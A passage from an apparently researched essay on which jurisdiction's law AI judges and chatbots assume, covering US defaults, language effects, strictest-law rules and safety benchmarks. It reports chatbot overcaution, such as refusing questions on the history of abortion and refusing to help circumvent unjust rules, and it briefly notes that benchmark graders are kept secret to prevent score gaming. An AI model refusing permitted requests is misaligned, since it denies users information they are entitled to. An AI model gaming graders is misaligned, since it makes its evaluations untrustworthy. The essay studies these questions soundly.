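Wang and Suresh chose questions whose answers depend heavily on the country. *WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) instead used 3,077 English questions that people had asked chatbots, on subjects from health and money to religion. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered them. An answer failed the test for US bias if the question gave no sign of a country and the answer relied on American agencies, laws or dollar amounts without saying they were American. For example, one user asked whether government agencies hire trainee appraisers. The failing answer listed the Internal Revenue Service and the Army Corps of Engineers and recommended the US government's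 jobs site.

About 9 percent of answers failed, rising to 13 percent with web search on. With search, Claude's failure rate roughly doubled, from about 10 to 21 percent, while Gemini's fell.

These rates are much lower than those from the audit, even for the same model. GPT-5.4 used US rules for 25 percent of Wang and Suresh's English questions, averaged over the three conditions, but without search it failed Ceron and colleagues' test only 3 to 5 percent of the time. The mix of questions explains much of the difference. Only 247 of Ceron and colleagues' 3,077 questions concerned legal matters, and a question about protein-rich foods can usually be answered without assuming a country. An answer that used American rules and said so also passed their test, while Wang and Suresh would have counted it as American. The 9 percent therefore describes how often an ordinary user meets an unstated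 American assumption, and is a poor guide to how often the assumption appears when the law matters.

This number is also less reliable. Two human annotators agreed poorly on this criterion. Their kappa was 0.28 at first and 0.40 after they discussed their disagreements, the lowest of any criterion for which Ceron and colleagues report agreement. A language model then did the scoring at scale. It matched the human reference labels on 83 percent of 31 test answers, but it may have missed American assumptions that are also built into it.

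### The country or the language

If chatbots defaulted to United States law, the audit's Chinese questions would have drawn American rules about as often as the English ones. Only ten of the 420 answers to the Chinese questions applied American rules, which nearly rules out such a default, at least in chatbots' answers.

The rival hypothesis is that the language of the request sets the country. It predicts the Chinese results well, but it does not determine which country's law should apply to a request in English. English is the main language of Britain, Australia and most of Canada, and an official language of India, Nigeria and Singapore. When the models had to give one answer, they chose the United States over four times as often as those six countries combined.

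A combination of the two best fits the evidence. The language narrows the choice to countries where people write it, and the model then picks the one that dominates the text, which is mainland China for Mandarin and the United States for English. Nobody has tested this rule on Spanish or Arabic, where no country dominates to the same degree, and Wang and Suresh propose such languages for future work.

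If a developer's training comparisons are all in English, the combined rule can't be distinguished from a plain United States default, because both set *j* to the United States. Once the comparisons include other languages, a judge that followed the combined rule would reward an answer in one language and mark down its exact translation in another.

Either way, many users would be judged under the wrong law. A Chinese student in Colorado who asks in Mandarin how many cannabis plants she may grow would get a verdict based on Chinese law, which forbids what her state allows. A Singaporean who asks the same question in English, the language of his schooling, would get a verdict based on American law, though growing cannabis could send him to prison in Singapore. Most people in Taiwan also speak Mandarin, but they live under different laws from those of the mainland. Even for harmful language,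 where the law matters less, it is unclear how well safety classifiers carry over between regions that share a language. *TWGuard* (2026) studies this question for Taiwan.

The developer's nationality matters much less than the language. In English, the Chinese models gave one-answer replies based on US rules more often than the American models did (81.1 against 69.6 percent).

### Why English leads to American rules

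Wang and Suresh suggest two main causes. One is the pretraining text, which models learn from first. Americans write a disproportionate share of the English web, and only about 8 percent of Llama 3's pretraining text was in languages other than English. If "income tax" usually appears near "Internal Revenue Service" in that text, a model asked about income tax will tend to mention the Internal Revenue Service. Chinese terms for government programs presumably appear mostly in writing about mainland China, which would explain the other half of the result.

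The other proposed cause comes later, when developers train a model on people's preferences between answers. If American annotators and product teams write and label much of that data, they may unknowingly prefer answers that suit American circumstances. Earlier studies compared models' opinions with international surveys and found them closest to those of people in the United States and parts of Western Europe.

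The audit cannot separate these causes because it tested only finished chatbots, which both had already shaped. It also cannot rule out effects of translation, or of hidden instructions that a company adds when people use its model over the internet. Hidden instructions cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Llama and the two Qwen models showed the same pattern when the researchers ran them on their own machines, where no company could add instructions. The Chinese models' strong preference for US rules also points towards the training text, since their developers had less reason to hire American annotators. But this evidence is only suggestive, because those developers may have used preference data made in the United States or trained on the outputs of American models.

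The cause of the bias matters for AI feedback because some judges have been pretrained but not trained on human preferences. Bai and colleagues typically used a pretrained model when the judge gave its verdict directly, and a model already trained on human preferences when the judge reasoned in writing first. If the bias comes from the pretraining text, both kinds of judge would have it. If it comes from annotators, the pretrained judge would be largely free of it, and a developer could reduce the bias by choosing a different judge.

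An experimenter could separate the two causes without access to any company's data. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B are each available in two versions, one from before preference training and one finished chatbot. Putting the 60 questions to both versions would show whether the assumption of American law was already there before preference training or appeared afterward. The earlier versions do not follow instructions well, so the experimenter would have to write the questions as text for the model to complete.

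### From answers to verdicts

The one-answer condition is much like the judge's task. A judge that must choose A or B cannot set several countries' laws side by side, as the chatbots often did when Wang and Suresh gave them no instruction. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) describe this effect more generally in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*. They use the term for cases in which a word or phrase has several legitimate meanings and a model settles on one. The causes they list include workflows that force a model to pick a single winner, and prompts that leave out details, which the model then fills in from patterns in its training data. For example, an image model asked for a picture of a woman in a kitchen has to choose her age and race, and it tends to choose whatever is most common. Their argument is conceptual, with no experiment, but the audit's results match its prediction.

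The 74.5 percent figure may not apply to judges, however. None of the 60 questions is about drugs, guns, abortion or sexuality, although a few touch on speech. A useful answer about unemployment insurance is hard to give without picking a country, because the amounts and agencies are specific to one. A verdict of "illegal" requires no such detail, so a judge could reach it without choosing a country. Even in the one-answer condition, 43 percent of the Chinese answers were generic, so pressure to commit does not always make a model choose a country.

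The percentage also differs from the weight *w* that decided the cannabis label. Wang and Suresh set the models to give nearly the same reply every time, so 74.5 percent is roughly the share of questions on which the models preferred American rules. A model that leaned towards US law by 60 to 40 on every question would give an American answer almost every time, and the audit would record close to 100 percent. As a judge that returns probabilities, the same model would still give the other countries 40 percent of the weight. The percentage could also understate the weight on some subjects, because a judge could be certain of US law on those and indifferent on others.

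A judge reads a principle, a conversation and two answers, and the principle may be in English even when the conversation is in Chinese. An English principle could make the judge more likely to apply American law, but nobody has measured how much more likely.

### Studies that come close

Several research groups have examined safety verdicts or legal judgment across countries, but each varied or measured something other than the assumed law.

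*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to answering this question. The study started with 50 requests about automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance. A model rewrote each one five times with the names, places and currencies of other countries, and six judge models then rated the requests and the answers. Llama 3.3 rated 81 percent of the requests safe and Gemma 3 only 13 percent, largely because Gemma put most of them in a middle category for requests with both good and bad uses.

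The researchers expected the right verdict to be the same in every country, so they treated changes of place as variation that a good judge should ignore. A test of applicable law has to allow the right verdict to differ by country, because financial advice that is lawful in one market can be an offense in another. The researchers plan to release their data, and sorting the verdicts by the country in each request would be a simple first check on whether the judges responded to place at all. It would not show what a judge assumes when a request mentions no place, since the rewritten requests include one.

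Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*, built 5,747 requests for help with crimes from Chinese and American court judgments. Of the twelve model versions tested, seven avoided helping more often in the Chinese cases and five in the American ones, and GPT-4o scored 57 percent on both. Models with a United States default might be expected to recognize American crimes more reliably and so refuse to help with them more often. The results are only weak evidence against such a default, because many of the crimes, such as robbery and smuggling, are illegal in both countries. The judge in this study scored answers against the offense named in the court's decision, so it never had to decide whose law applied.

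The same overlap limits any test built from a list of ordinary crimes. *LJ-Bench* (2026) takes its crime types from California law and the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes. Its developers found a counterpart for each type in Canadian law, Chinese law and United Nations instruments. That makes the benchmark useful in many countries, but a judge that applied Canadian law could get the same score as one that applied American law.

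*CrossLex* (2026) avoids this problem by testing points on which the laws of China, California and Germany differ, and some of its answer options contain planted errors that confuse one jurisdiction with another. But it measures legal reasoning, and a model can know the laws of all three jurisdictions and still assume the wrong one when a request names none. In *IndicSafe* (2026), GPT-4o's verdicts on a sample of 3,000 answers agreed fairly well with those of eighteen bilingual South Asian annotators (kappa 0.64). Those verdicts were about safety, and a safe answer can still describe the wrong country's law.

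The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a multilingual safety classifier from the Chinese company Alibaba and lists among its limitations that the verdicts may not adequately reflect regional legal frameworks. The classifier has no mechanism for taking a user's location into account. If neither the text nor the instructions indicate a country, it has to rely on whatever it absorbed in training, which the report does not specify.

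A direct test would be inexpensive. It could use the handgun and the 19-year-old's beer from the table of predicted verdicts, because Chinese law reverses the American verdict on both: it bans private handguns and sets the drinking age at 18. An experimenter could give a judge both requests in English and in Chinese, with a principle about illegal activity and no mention of place. A judge that defaults to United States law would favor helping with the handgun and mark down help with the beer in both languages. If the language determines which country's law the judge applies, both verdicts would reverse in Chinese.

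The pair of requests also helps separate a change of assumed country from a general effect of language. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that some judges change their safety verdicts when the same text appears in another language. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, gave matching verdicts on regulated advice only about 80 percent of the time across six languages. A judge that was merely harsher in Chinese would mark down both requests, and an erratic one would show no pattern. Only a change of assumed country would make the judge stricter about the gun and more lenient about the beer.

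## Do judges apply the strictest law?

A judge that does not know where a user lives could mark down any answer that helps with an act that is a crime in any country. Chatbots' behavior suggests that their judges do not do this consistently. ChatGPT sends people in countries with strict abortion laws to a website that supplies abortion pills, and on some subjects chatbots' answers change when the user mentions a place. However, a few refusals look as if they follow the strictest law.

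### Which laws the judge compares

"The strictest law" means little until someone specifies which laws the judge compares. Take a set *S* of jurisdictions. The rule is then:

Strict(*a*, *S*) is true if Illegal(*a*, *j*, *t*, *p*) is true for at least one *j* in *S*.

The widest *S* includes every jurisdiction in the world. A narrower one includes only the countries where the company offers its chatbot, and the narrowest includes only the places where the user could plausibly be, given the conversation.

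Suppose a user says she lives in Canada and asks about growing four cannabis plants. The widest version gives the verdict "illegal" because Singapore, among others, forbids it. The second version gives the same verdict if the company has customers in Singapore. Under the narrowest version, *S* contains only Canadian provinces and territories, but the verdict is still "illegal" because Quebec bans home growing. If she says she lives in Toronto, *S* contains only Ontario and the verdict becomes "legal".

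The first two versions ignore what the user says about her location, so a chatbot whose answers change with the stated country follows neither of them. The narrowest version takes her stated location into account, but it needs a cutoff for which countries count as "plausible". With a cutoff of 5 percent, the judge would ignore ten countries that each have a 4 percent probability and all forbid the act, even though there is a 40 percent chance that the user lives in one of them.

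### Weighing two kinds of mistake

Adding the probabilities up avoids this problem. Call *q* the total probability of the jurisdictions that forbid the act. A judge that flags the act prefers the refusal, and with probability 1 − *q* this is a mistake, with a cost of C_over. A judge that doesn't flag it has helped with a crime with probability *q*, at a cost of C_miss. Flagging is the cheaper choice on average when

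*q* × C_miss > (1 − *q*) × C_over,

which rearranges to

*q* > C_over / (C_over + C_miss).

Suppose an act is lawful in places with a combined weight of 0.9 and a crime in places with a combined weight of 0.1. If missing a crime is as bad as wrongly refusing a request, the threshold for flagging is 0.5 and the judge does not flag the act. If missing a crime is 19 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/20, or 0.05, and the judge flags the act even though nine users in ten could do it lawfully. The verdict switches when missing a crime is nine times as bad.

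In the earlier cannabis example, which used invented probabilities, the judge preferred the refusal once the weight on the country that forbids cannabis passed 4/7. A judge that minimized expected loss would switch at the same point if it treated a wrong refusal as a third worse than wrong help.

The strictest-law rule corresponds to a threshold of zero, which is correct only if wrong refusals do no harm. If they do any harm, the rule gives rare bans too much weight. Flagging an act that is a crime for one user in a thousand, for example, is justified only if a missed crime does more than 999 times as much harm as a wrong refusal.

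Using only two costs is a simplification. Singapore punishes cannabis far more harshly than Quebec does, so a more careful judge would give each country its own C_miss. It would also lower C_miss when the answer is unlikely to change what the user does, for example because she already knows the law.

### Why the rule spreads

Under the widest version, a ban in one small country is enough for a request to count as illegal. Suppose each of 195 countries banned a given act with probability 0.02, independently of the others. The probability that none of them banned it would be 0.98^195, or about 0.02, so at least one would ban it about 98 percent of the time, though any particular country would almost certainly allow it. The probability of at least one ban falls to 64 percent with 50 countries in *S* and to 10 percent with five.

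However, countries don't legislate independently. Many former British colonies inherited similar penal codes, European Union members carry out the same directives, and governments copy their neighbors. This correlation lowers the chance that at least one country bans the act. If the 195 countries formed 30 independent blocs whose members always had identical laws, the chance would be about 45 percent. If all 195 always agreed, it would be 2 percent.

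But 0.02 is far too low for some subjects on which countries disagree. About a third of UN member states criminalize same-sex acts, so even a judge that checked only a few random countries would probably find a ban.

### The case for the rule, and its price

A developer that trains one model for every market cannot use different labels for each country. If the judge applies the strictest law, the developer can sell the same model everywhere with little risk that it will help anyone break a local law. The judge also does not have to guess a location that the user never mentioned.

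Legal risk is the most practical argument for applying the strictest law. Under HB7, the Texas law on mailing abortion pills, a successful plaintiff wins at least $100,000, according to KFF's *Texas Governor Signs Bill to Stop the Mailing of Medication Abortion* (2025). A plaintiff unrelated to the fetus can keep only $10,000 and must give the rest to charity. HB7 covers people who make, mail, prescribe or provide pills, which a chatbot does not do. But another Texas bill would have allowed claims against any computer service that gave Texans access to information that helps them get an abortion. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in *Texas Bill Takes Aim at Online Speech About Abortion Pills* that a company's only real protection would be to "act as if the Texas provisions are immediately and impenetrably enforceable". That bill did not become law, but a cautious company could reasonably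 expect others like it.

A company might be stricter than its users would want because it pays the damages if it gives illegal help, while the user bears most of the harm from a wrong refusal. A company that counts only its own losses sets C_over in the formula too low and flags too much.

Some company rules already work this way. KFF Health News' *Sex, Abortion Are Taboo Topics For Meta Chatbots, Leaked Papers Show* describes leaked guidelines that completely ban helping minors get an abortion, though Meta disputes the claims. Some US states let minors have abortions without their parents' involvement, so such a ban extends the stricter states' approach to everyone.

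Under the widest version, no user anywhere could learn from the AI how to get an abortion, because some countries, such as El Salvador, ban it completely. A traveler in Spain couldn't get help with a VPN, because China forbids unapproved ones. A gay couple in Amsterdam couldn't get advice on their relationship. The second version would have nearly the same effect for any company with customers in most of the world.

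The rule can also make every option illegal. Afghanistan requires women to cover their faces in public, and France fines people who do so. A strictest-law judge that considered both countries would have to mark down both advice to cover the face in public and advice to leave it uncovered.

A single model can also apply different standards in different countries. After training, a company can block an answer in one country, as online platforms do, or have the chatbot ask where the user is. These objections have less force against the narrowest version of the rule, under which the model would refuse the couple in Amsterdam only if it had some reason to think they lived elsewhere.

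### Cannabis in a safety benchmark

A well-known early sign of strictness came from M-ALERT, a benchmark that Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *LLMs Lost in Translation*. It contains about 15,000 prompts in each of five languages, sorted into 32 risk categories. LlamaGuard-3, a safety classifier from Meta, rates a model's answer to each prompt as safe or unsafe. The researchers called a model safe only if at least 99 percent of its answers were rated safe.

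Cannabis was one of the lowest-scoring categories. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, passed 90 percent of the cannabis prompts in English and 83 percent in German. Germany had legalized growing the plant at home before the researchers published these scores.

Friedrich and colleagues pointed out that cannabis is legal in some countries, so a lower score in that category doesn't necessarily mean that a model is unsafe. Overall scores rose by around 2 percent when they left out the two outlier categories, cannabis and propaganda, and fell by about 1 percent on average when they gave those categories more weight. A 2 percent rise is large when many models scored between 95 and 99.

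A judge that applied the strictest law would count help with cannabis as unsafe, but so would one that applied US federal law or associated cannabis with crime. The scores for tobacco also make it doubtful that law was the cause. Adults can buy tobacco in nearly every country, yet GPT-4o passed only 88 percent of the tobacco prompts in English and 84 percent in German, about the same as for cannabis. Some of those prompts may have involved children, but LlamaGuard-3 could also have marked answers unsafe because smoking is harmful.

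The low score on propaganda is even weaker evidence of strict law. One answer counted as unsafe was a mock news story by Llama 3.1 in which Donald Trump declares himself the greatest burger connoisseur of all time. Propaganda had not stood out in an earlier, English-only version of the benchmark, whose classifier had no separate heading for it, so the change of classifier probably explains much of the low score.

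### Abortion answers by state and country

Audits of finished chatbots are only indirect evidence about judges. Training for helpfulness, company filters and hidden instructions also shape what a chatbot writes, so a chatbot could help with a request even if a strict judge was used to train it. Still, if judges had regularly applied the strictest law in the world, chatbots trained on their feedback would tend to refuse questions about abortion pills, and naming a state in the question would make little difference.

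ChatGPT often does not apply the strictest law. Women on Web, a nonprofit that supplies abortion pills, reports in its research summary *Artificial intelligence pathways to abortion care* (2026) that its clicks from ChatGPT rose from 431 in 2024 to 8,623 in 2025. Requests for pills from those visitors rose from 38 to 1,167. Ten countries, led by the Philippines, Peru, Brazil, Poland and Mexico, produced 57 percent of the clicks, and most of the ten have highly restrictive abortion laws.

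These numbers are hard to reconcile with any version of the strictest-law rule. Even the narrowest version would have led ChatGPT to refuse a user it could tell was in the Philippines. However, the data do not show how many people it refused, and part of the growth must come from increased use of ChatGPT.

For a short time in December 2025, ChatGPT did refuse to explain how to get an abortion in Texas, saying it couldn't help, "especially in a way that might break local laws". A few days later it answered the same question with practical information. Mashable's *Abortion resources, and sometimes misinformation, proliferate on ChatGPT* (2025) verified the episode and suggested that news coverage of HB7, OpenAI's safeguards or chance might explain it. The refusal's mention of local law fits the narrowest version of the rule, but a lasting preference from training is an unlikely cause because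 the answer changed so quickly.

Another test, six months earlier, found no such refusal. For *Read ChatGPT's Chilling Instructions To Young Girl Seeking Covert Abortion*, published in the conservative outlet The Daily Wire, Le Mahieu (2025) told ChatGPT that the user was in Tennessee, which bans nearly all abortions. The chatbot mentioned the ban but still offered options, including travel to another state. The article objects to this help, so Le Mahieu had no reason to exaggerate how careful ChatGPT was.

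The location a user gives seems to affect how much of the answer is about law more than whether she gets an answer. I Need an A, a US abortion information service, told Mashable that chatbots consistently begin with local law. Nedjma Benzekri, who runs the health technology company Women First Digital, said that a woman in Nigeria may get only legal information, while a woman in a less restrictive country gets a fuller account of how to find care. Both reports come from people who work in the field, and neither includes a controlled comparison.

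The language of a question can have a similar effect when the user names no place. Notes from Poland's *ChatGPT more conservative in Polish finds academic study* (2025) reports on a study which found that ChatGPT was more likely to use words such as "murderer" when asked in Polish about a woman having an abortion than when asked in Swedish. The researchers attribute this to the Polish and Swedish texts used in training. If chatbots took the harshest attitude in the world as their standard, their answers would not depend on the language of the question.

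### Errors towards and away from strictness

A chatbot that answers a request instead of refusing it can still misstate the law. If it tends to apply the laws of stricter places, its answers should be least reliable where the law is most permissive.

In the pilot study *Can an LLM tell me if I can legally get an abortion?*, Encarnación and Metaxa put six questions about abortion law in Alabama, Pennsylvania and New Jersey to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and repeated each one three times. Alabama bans abortion, Pennsylvania allows it until 24 weeks with many restrictions, and New Jersey sets no limit. The models gave the most wrong answers about New Jersey, the least restrictive of the three. In one of them, ChatGPT claimed that the state requires a 24-hour wait before an abortion, which it does not.

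The model could have picked up the waiting period from the many US states that have one, without selecting the strictest law. The sample is also small, with 108 long answers across three states and two models, both since replaced by newer ones. About a third of the long answers contained something false or misleading, so the invented rule was one error among many.

A larger problem is that models sometimes mix up states even when the question names one. *Right Number, Wrong State?* (2026) tested Claude and GPT on states' income limits for public health coverage of infants, pregnant women and parents. About 13 percent of Claude's responses and 20 percent of GPT's gave a wrong figure that matched another state's, though some of these matches may be coincidences. GPT gave New York's limit for infants when asked about New Mexico, and Maryland's limit for pregnant women when asked about Louisiana.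 Both wrong limits are more generous than the correct ones, so GPT did not apply the stricter rule in these cases.

Other failures on abortion have little to do with law. Campaign for Accountability (2025), an American watchdog group, tested five chatbots and search tools on abortion pills and found that they directed users to a hotline run by an anti-abortion organization. *Irish MEPs write to Health Minister* (Moore, 2026) describes an investigation by the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, which found that in Europe at least one query in four produced a link to an anti-abortion website. A user who follows such a link may be worse off than one who is refused, because she may not realize she has been steered away from care.

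*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 refused a prompt on the topic "Abortion" in all 100 reruns, 88 times explicitly and 12 times less directly. It also refused "History of abortion" and "Abortion in the United States". The strictest abortion law may not explain these refusals. The reasons given in the monitored refusals included "potentially dangerous procedural details" and medical dosages, which are about physical danger. Those may not be the real reasons, but hardly any country outlaws writing about the history of abortion.

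Users can't tell which rule a model applies. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), participants worried that chatbots might censor information about abortion and contraception in some states. Most providers have rules against illegal activities, but it is unclear whether those rules cover abortion where it is a crime.

### VPNs

As of early December 2026, no published audit appears to have compared chatbots' advice on VPNs across countries. The closest research, *Blind Refusal* (2026), covers rule-breaking more generally. It examines requests for help getting around rules that are unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority, and finds that models refuse them. The study distinguishes usable help from short refusals and from long replies that do not enable the user to do the task. It also records whether the model considered reasons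 the rule might not deserve to be obeyed.

A model that defers to whatever rule the user describes would probably help someone use a VPN to read a newspaper, but refuse once he explains that his government has blocked it. The refusal would look like the narrowest version of a strictest-law rule, although the model would not have consulted any law.

Identical answers for users in every country would be just as ambiguous, because a judge could give them either by applying the widest strictest-law rule or by ignoring national law. To tell which, an experimenter could ask a judge to compare a helpful answer about VPNs with a refusal three times, for a user in Canada, a user in China and a user who mentions no place. Under the widest rule, the judge would prefer the refusal every time. Under the narrowest, it would prefer the refusal for the user in China and probably for the user who mentions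 no place, who might be in China. A judge that ignored national law would most likely prefer the helpful answer in all three cases.

### LGBT topics

Vicsek, Zajko and colleagues (2025) varied the user's country more directly in *Cross-cultural challenges in generative AI*. They sent ChatGPT 3.5 and Google's Bard eight hostile statements, such as that being gay is immoral or that gay people should not marry. They sent each statement without background and then with an added line saying the user lived in Russia, lived in Saudi Arabia, was an Orthodox Christian or was a conservative Muslim. They collected 800 replies in February 2024.

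Both chatbots' support for LGBT people varied considerably with the background the user gave. ChatGPT often stressed that cultures differ and deserve respect, while Bard more often referred to human rights. Under the widest version of the strictest-law rule, a user who gave no background would have received the same answer as one who mentioned Saudi Arabia. However, the statements were opinions and the study measured support, so the results are better evidence of tone than of whether a model would call a relationship illegal. Both chatbots are also several generations old.

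In the largest audit, *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 1,118 sensitive queries in 13 languages to 15 models through connections in 12 countries, without telling the models the location. The queries covered sexuality, religion, politics, hate speech and general dangers. The researchers collected more than 700,000 replies and counted both refusals and "soft moderation", such as evasive or partial answers.

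Queries sent from Russia were moderated the most, possibly because the models or the companies' filters took Russian law into account, but other results do not fit that explanation. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated statements about German politics at a 45 percent higher rate when they came from India than when they came from Germany, and no obvious Indian law accounts for that. Replies in Zulu were evasive 24.9 percent of the time, against 14.3 percent in German, though South Africa, where most Zulu speakers live, allows gay couples to marry and ranks among the freer countries in the study. Lipphardt and colleagues suspect gaps in the training data or deliberate bias.

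Moderation also varied by developer. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku moderated the German queries on sexuality nearly twice as often as xAI's Grok 2. The same German and foreign laws applied to both models, so a shared rule of following the strictest law cannot explain the gap.

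## Do judges use a general idea of crime?

A judge might also follow the general-crime default and go by how much an act resembles crime. Two industry safety benchmarks use a similar standard by design. Chatbots partly fit this pattern, since they refuse to help with violence more often than with gambling or drug offenses. But nobody appears to have directly tested whether a judge follows this default, and a model's idea of crime may itself be largely American.

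### Wrong in itself or wrong because forbidden

Lawyers have had a version of this idea for five hundred years. They call an act *malum in se* if it is wrong in itself, and *malum prohibitum* if it is wrong only because a law forbids it. Murder is the standard example of a wrong in itself. An American business that receives more than $10,000 in cash must report the payment to the tax authorities, and deliberately failing to do so is a crime, but hardly anyone would think the failure wrong if the law did not require the report.

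The distinction between acts that are wrong in themselves and acts that are merely forbidden first appears in an English case of 1496, according to the law review note *Eliminating the (Absurd) Distinction Between Malum In Se and Malum Prohibitum Crimes* (1995). It began as a limit on royal power. The king could permit someone to commit a merely forbidden offense, but not a wrong in itself. An accidental killing was also murder if the defendant was doing something wrong in itself at the time, and manslaughter if he was doing something merely forbidden. In the 1760s the jurist William Blackstone gave the idea its best-known form, arguing that murder, theft and perjury became no more wicked when Parliament banned them, because God had already forbidden them.

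American courts have continued to distinguish crimes that are wrong in themselves from those that are merely forbidden. Prosecutors generally have to prove a guilty mind for the first kind, but often not for the second. The distinction has also helped courts decide whether a defendant gets a jury. The note cites a 1987 ruling that treated drunk driving as wrong in itself and a 1977 ruling that treated speeding as merely forbidden.

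Critics object that judges can't make the distinction without using their own morals. The note's main example is abortion, where either label would contradict the moral views of roughly half of Americans. The note proposes that courts drop the distinction and leave moral decisions to legislatures. *Crimes Mala in Se* (2006), an article on criminal justice, describes definitions so vague that the analyst has little to go on except examples. It also cites an older objection that the distinction fails when applied to specific crimes. Blackstone's own views support the critics. He condemned sex between men, which English law then punished with death, as a crime against nature.

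Green (2015), in *Conceptual Utility of Malum Prohibitum*, keeps the distinction but treats it as a matter of degree, so an offense could be 80 percent wrong in itself and 20 percent wrong because the law forbids it. Drunk driving fits this view. It is dangerous whatever the law says, but a driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.06 percent is under the limit in Nevada and over it in Utah.

### What resemblance predicts

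A language model has no official list of acts that are wrong in themselves. It learns from text which acts tend to appear near words such as "victim" and "arrest", so its version of the distinction would be a degree of resemblance, somewhat like Green's percentages. Let *s*(*a*) be how strongly an act *a* resembles crime, from 0 to 1. A simple model of the general-crime default is then

P("illegal") = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*s*(*a*) − *θ*))),

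where *θ* is the resemblance at which the judge is undecided and *k* sets how sharply its verdict changes around that point.

For illustration, let *θ* = 0.5 and *k* = 10. If an assault has a resemblance of 0.95, the judge would call it illegal with probability 0.99. Milder wording that lowers the resemblance to 0.85 would reduce that probability only to 0.97. If a weekly poker game for money has a resemblance of 0.55, the probability would be 0.62. The same reduction in resemblance, to 0.45, would lower it to 0.38, so the more likely verdict would change from illegal to legal.

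A judge using this default would therefore give firm verdicts on assault and ordinary fraud, but unstable ones on gambling, drugs and licensing. Fraud also has unclear boundaries, and Germany did not make insider trading a crime until 1994. The judge would mostly treat licensing offenses as legal, because they rarely sound like crimes. Many US states, for example, require a license to cut hair for money, but Britain does not.

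The formula has no term for the country. A judge that followed it exactly would give a question about handguns the same label whether the user mentioned Dallas, Leeds or no place at all, but it could change its verdict if the user wrote "a few friends playing cards" instead of "illegal gambling". A judge that applied national law would instead revise its verdict when the country changed and keep it when only the wording did.

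### Benchmarks that chose a general standard

The first AI safety benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, had 13 categories of hazard, several of them named after crimes. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons for not defining the categories by legality alone. Laws differ between countries, even those with similar legal systems. Laws often have gaps and are hard to understand. Deciding whether a particular act is legal takes a trained lawyer. AI companies already forbid some uses of their models that the law allows.

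A category could qualify because the harm was widely and internationally recognized as illegal, or because it posed unusually high risks to society or to individuals. For the legal criterion, Vidgen and colleagues point to the Model Codes for Post-Conflict Criminal Justice, a template for countries rebuilding their legal systems after a war. They left out acts that usually lead only to a fine, such as littering and speeding, or only to a civil case, such as breaking a contract. These exclusions remove much of what lawyers would call wrong only because the law forbids it.

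Wide recognition is a different rule from resemblance, and it can be stated exactly:

Consensus(*a*) is true if Illegal(*a*, *j*, *t*, *p*) is true for at least a share *τ* of all jurisdictions *j*.

If *τ* is one half, sex between men counts as legal, because only about a third of countries forbid it, and growing cannabis for pleasure counts as illegal, because most countries ban it. The strictest-law rule sets *τ* so low that one country's ban is enough to make an act illegal. A consensus rule is much less strict, but it still gives the wrong answer when a country's law differs from the majority's, as for a Canadian who legally grows four cannabis plants. Vidgen and colleagues do not give a value for *τ* or count countries, so anyone applying their criterion has to estimate how common a ban is.

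Vidgen and colleagues' own list shows how hard that is. It includes prostitution among the sex-related crimes, although Germany and New Zealand, among others, allow it. It also includes buying or using "illegal, highly regulated or unregistered items", which cannot be identified without knowing the local law. The benchmark avoids this problem for child sexual exploitation. Vidgen and colleagues note that countries define childhood differently, but they set the limit at 18, which the judge can apply without knowing the local law.

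The judge in this benchmark was an early version of Meta's LlamaGuard, whose categories include criminal planning and controlled substances. It flagged 27,045 of 560,170 answers as unsafe. Three human annotators checked a sample of 660 flagged answers and, by majority vote, judged only 358 (54 percent) unsafe. The researchers did not break down the errors by category, so it is unclear whether LlamaGuard identified crime too often or made some other mistake.

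The next version, AILuminate 1.0, has 12 hazard categories and 24,000 prompts. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes its definitions of physical and nonphysical hazards as a baseline "for all models in all regions". The benchmark treats every location alike. Version 1.0 supports only US English, but MLCommons planned to apply the same policies in French, Simplified Chinese and Hindi. This version no longer lists prostitution as an example of sex-related crime.

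The definitions still rely on law without specifying which jurisdiction's. Drug crimes include "unlawfully creating or using regulated substances", and weapons crimes include the "illegal manufacture of firearms". US federal law lets most adults make a gun at home for their own use, while doing so in Britain could lead to a long prison sentence. An annotator in Denver and one in Singapore could both follow the instruction to set aside their personal views and still disagree about whether growing cannabis at home is a drug crime.

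Human annotations helped to train and check the models that grade answers in AILuminate, so the annotators' understanding of "unlawfully" may have influenced the grades. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, because MLCommons keeps the exact models and their training data secret to stop developers from using the graders as a filter that would guarantee a perfect score.

A developer may train its models with instructions quite different from a benchmark's. But a developer that wants a good score has a reason to prefer the answers the benchmark rewards, so a general standard for testing could also become one for training.

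### Requests built from court cases

The court-case study by Wang and colleagues offers the broadest evidence on how chatbots treat different kinds of crime, with requests covering 269 types of offense. The researchers removed names and places from the judgments and had a language model retell each case in the first person, usually as a plan not yet carried out. They then added a question, drawing its aim at random from a list written by legal experts. Some aims would help the person commit the crime, such as preparing tools, and others would help them escape blame afterward, such as falsely claiming self-defense. The Chinese cases were in Mandarin and the American ones in English.

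Another model, GPT-4o, scored the answers of ten chatbots, two of which were tested both with and without extended reasoning. The table shows results for seven of the chatbots, in percent. An answer counted as naming the offense only if it gave the right kind of charge, such as fraud or smuggling. Calling something "illegal" was not enough.

| Model | Avoided helping, Chinese cases | Avoided helping, US cases | Named the offense, Chinese cases | Named the offense, US cases |
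|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 85 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82 | 67 | 74 | 52 |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 76 | 44 | 47 | 45 |
| o3-mini | 60 | 71 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 57 | 57 | 7 | 15 |
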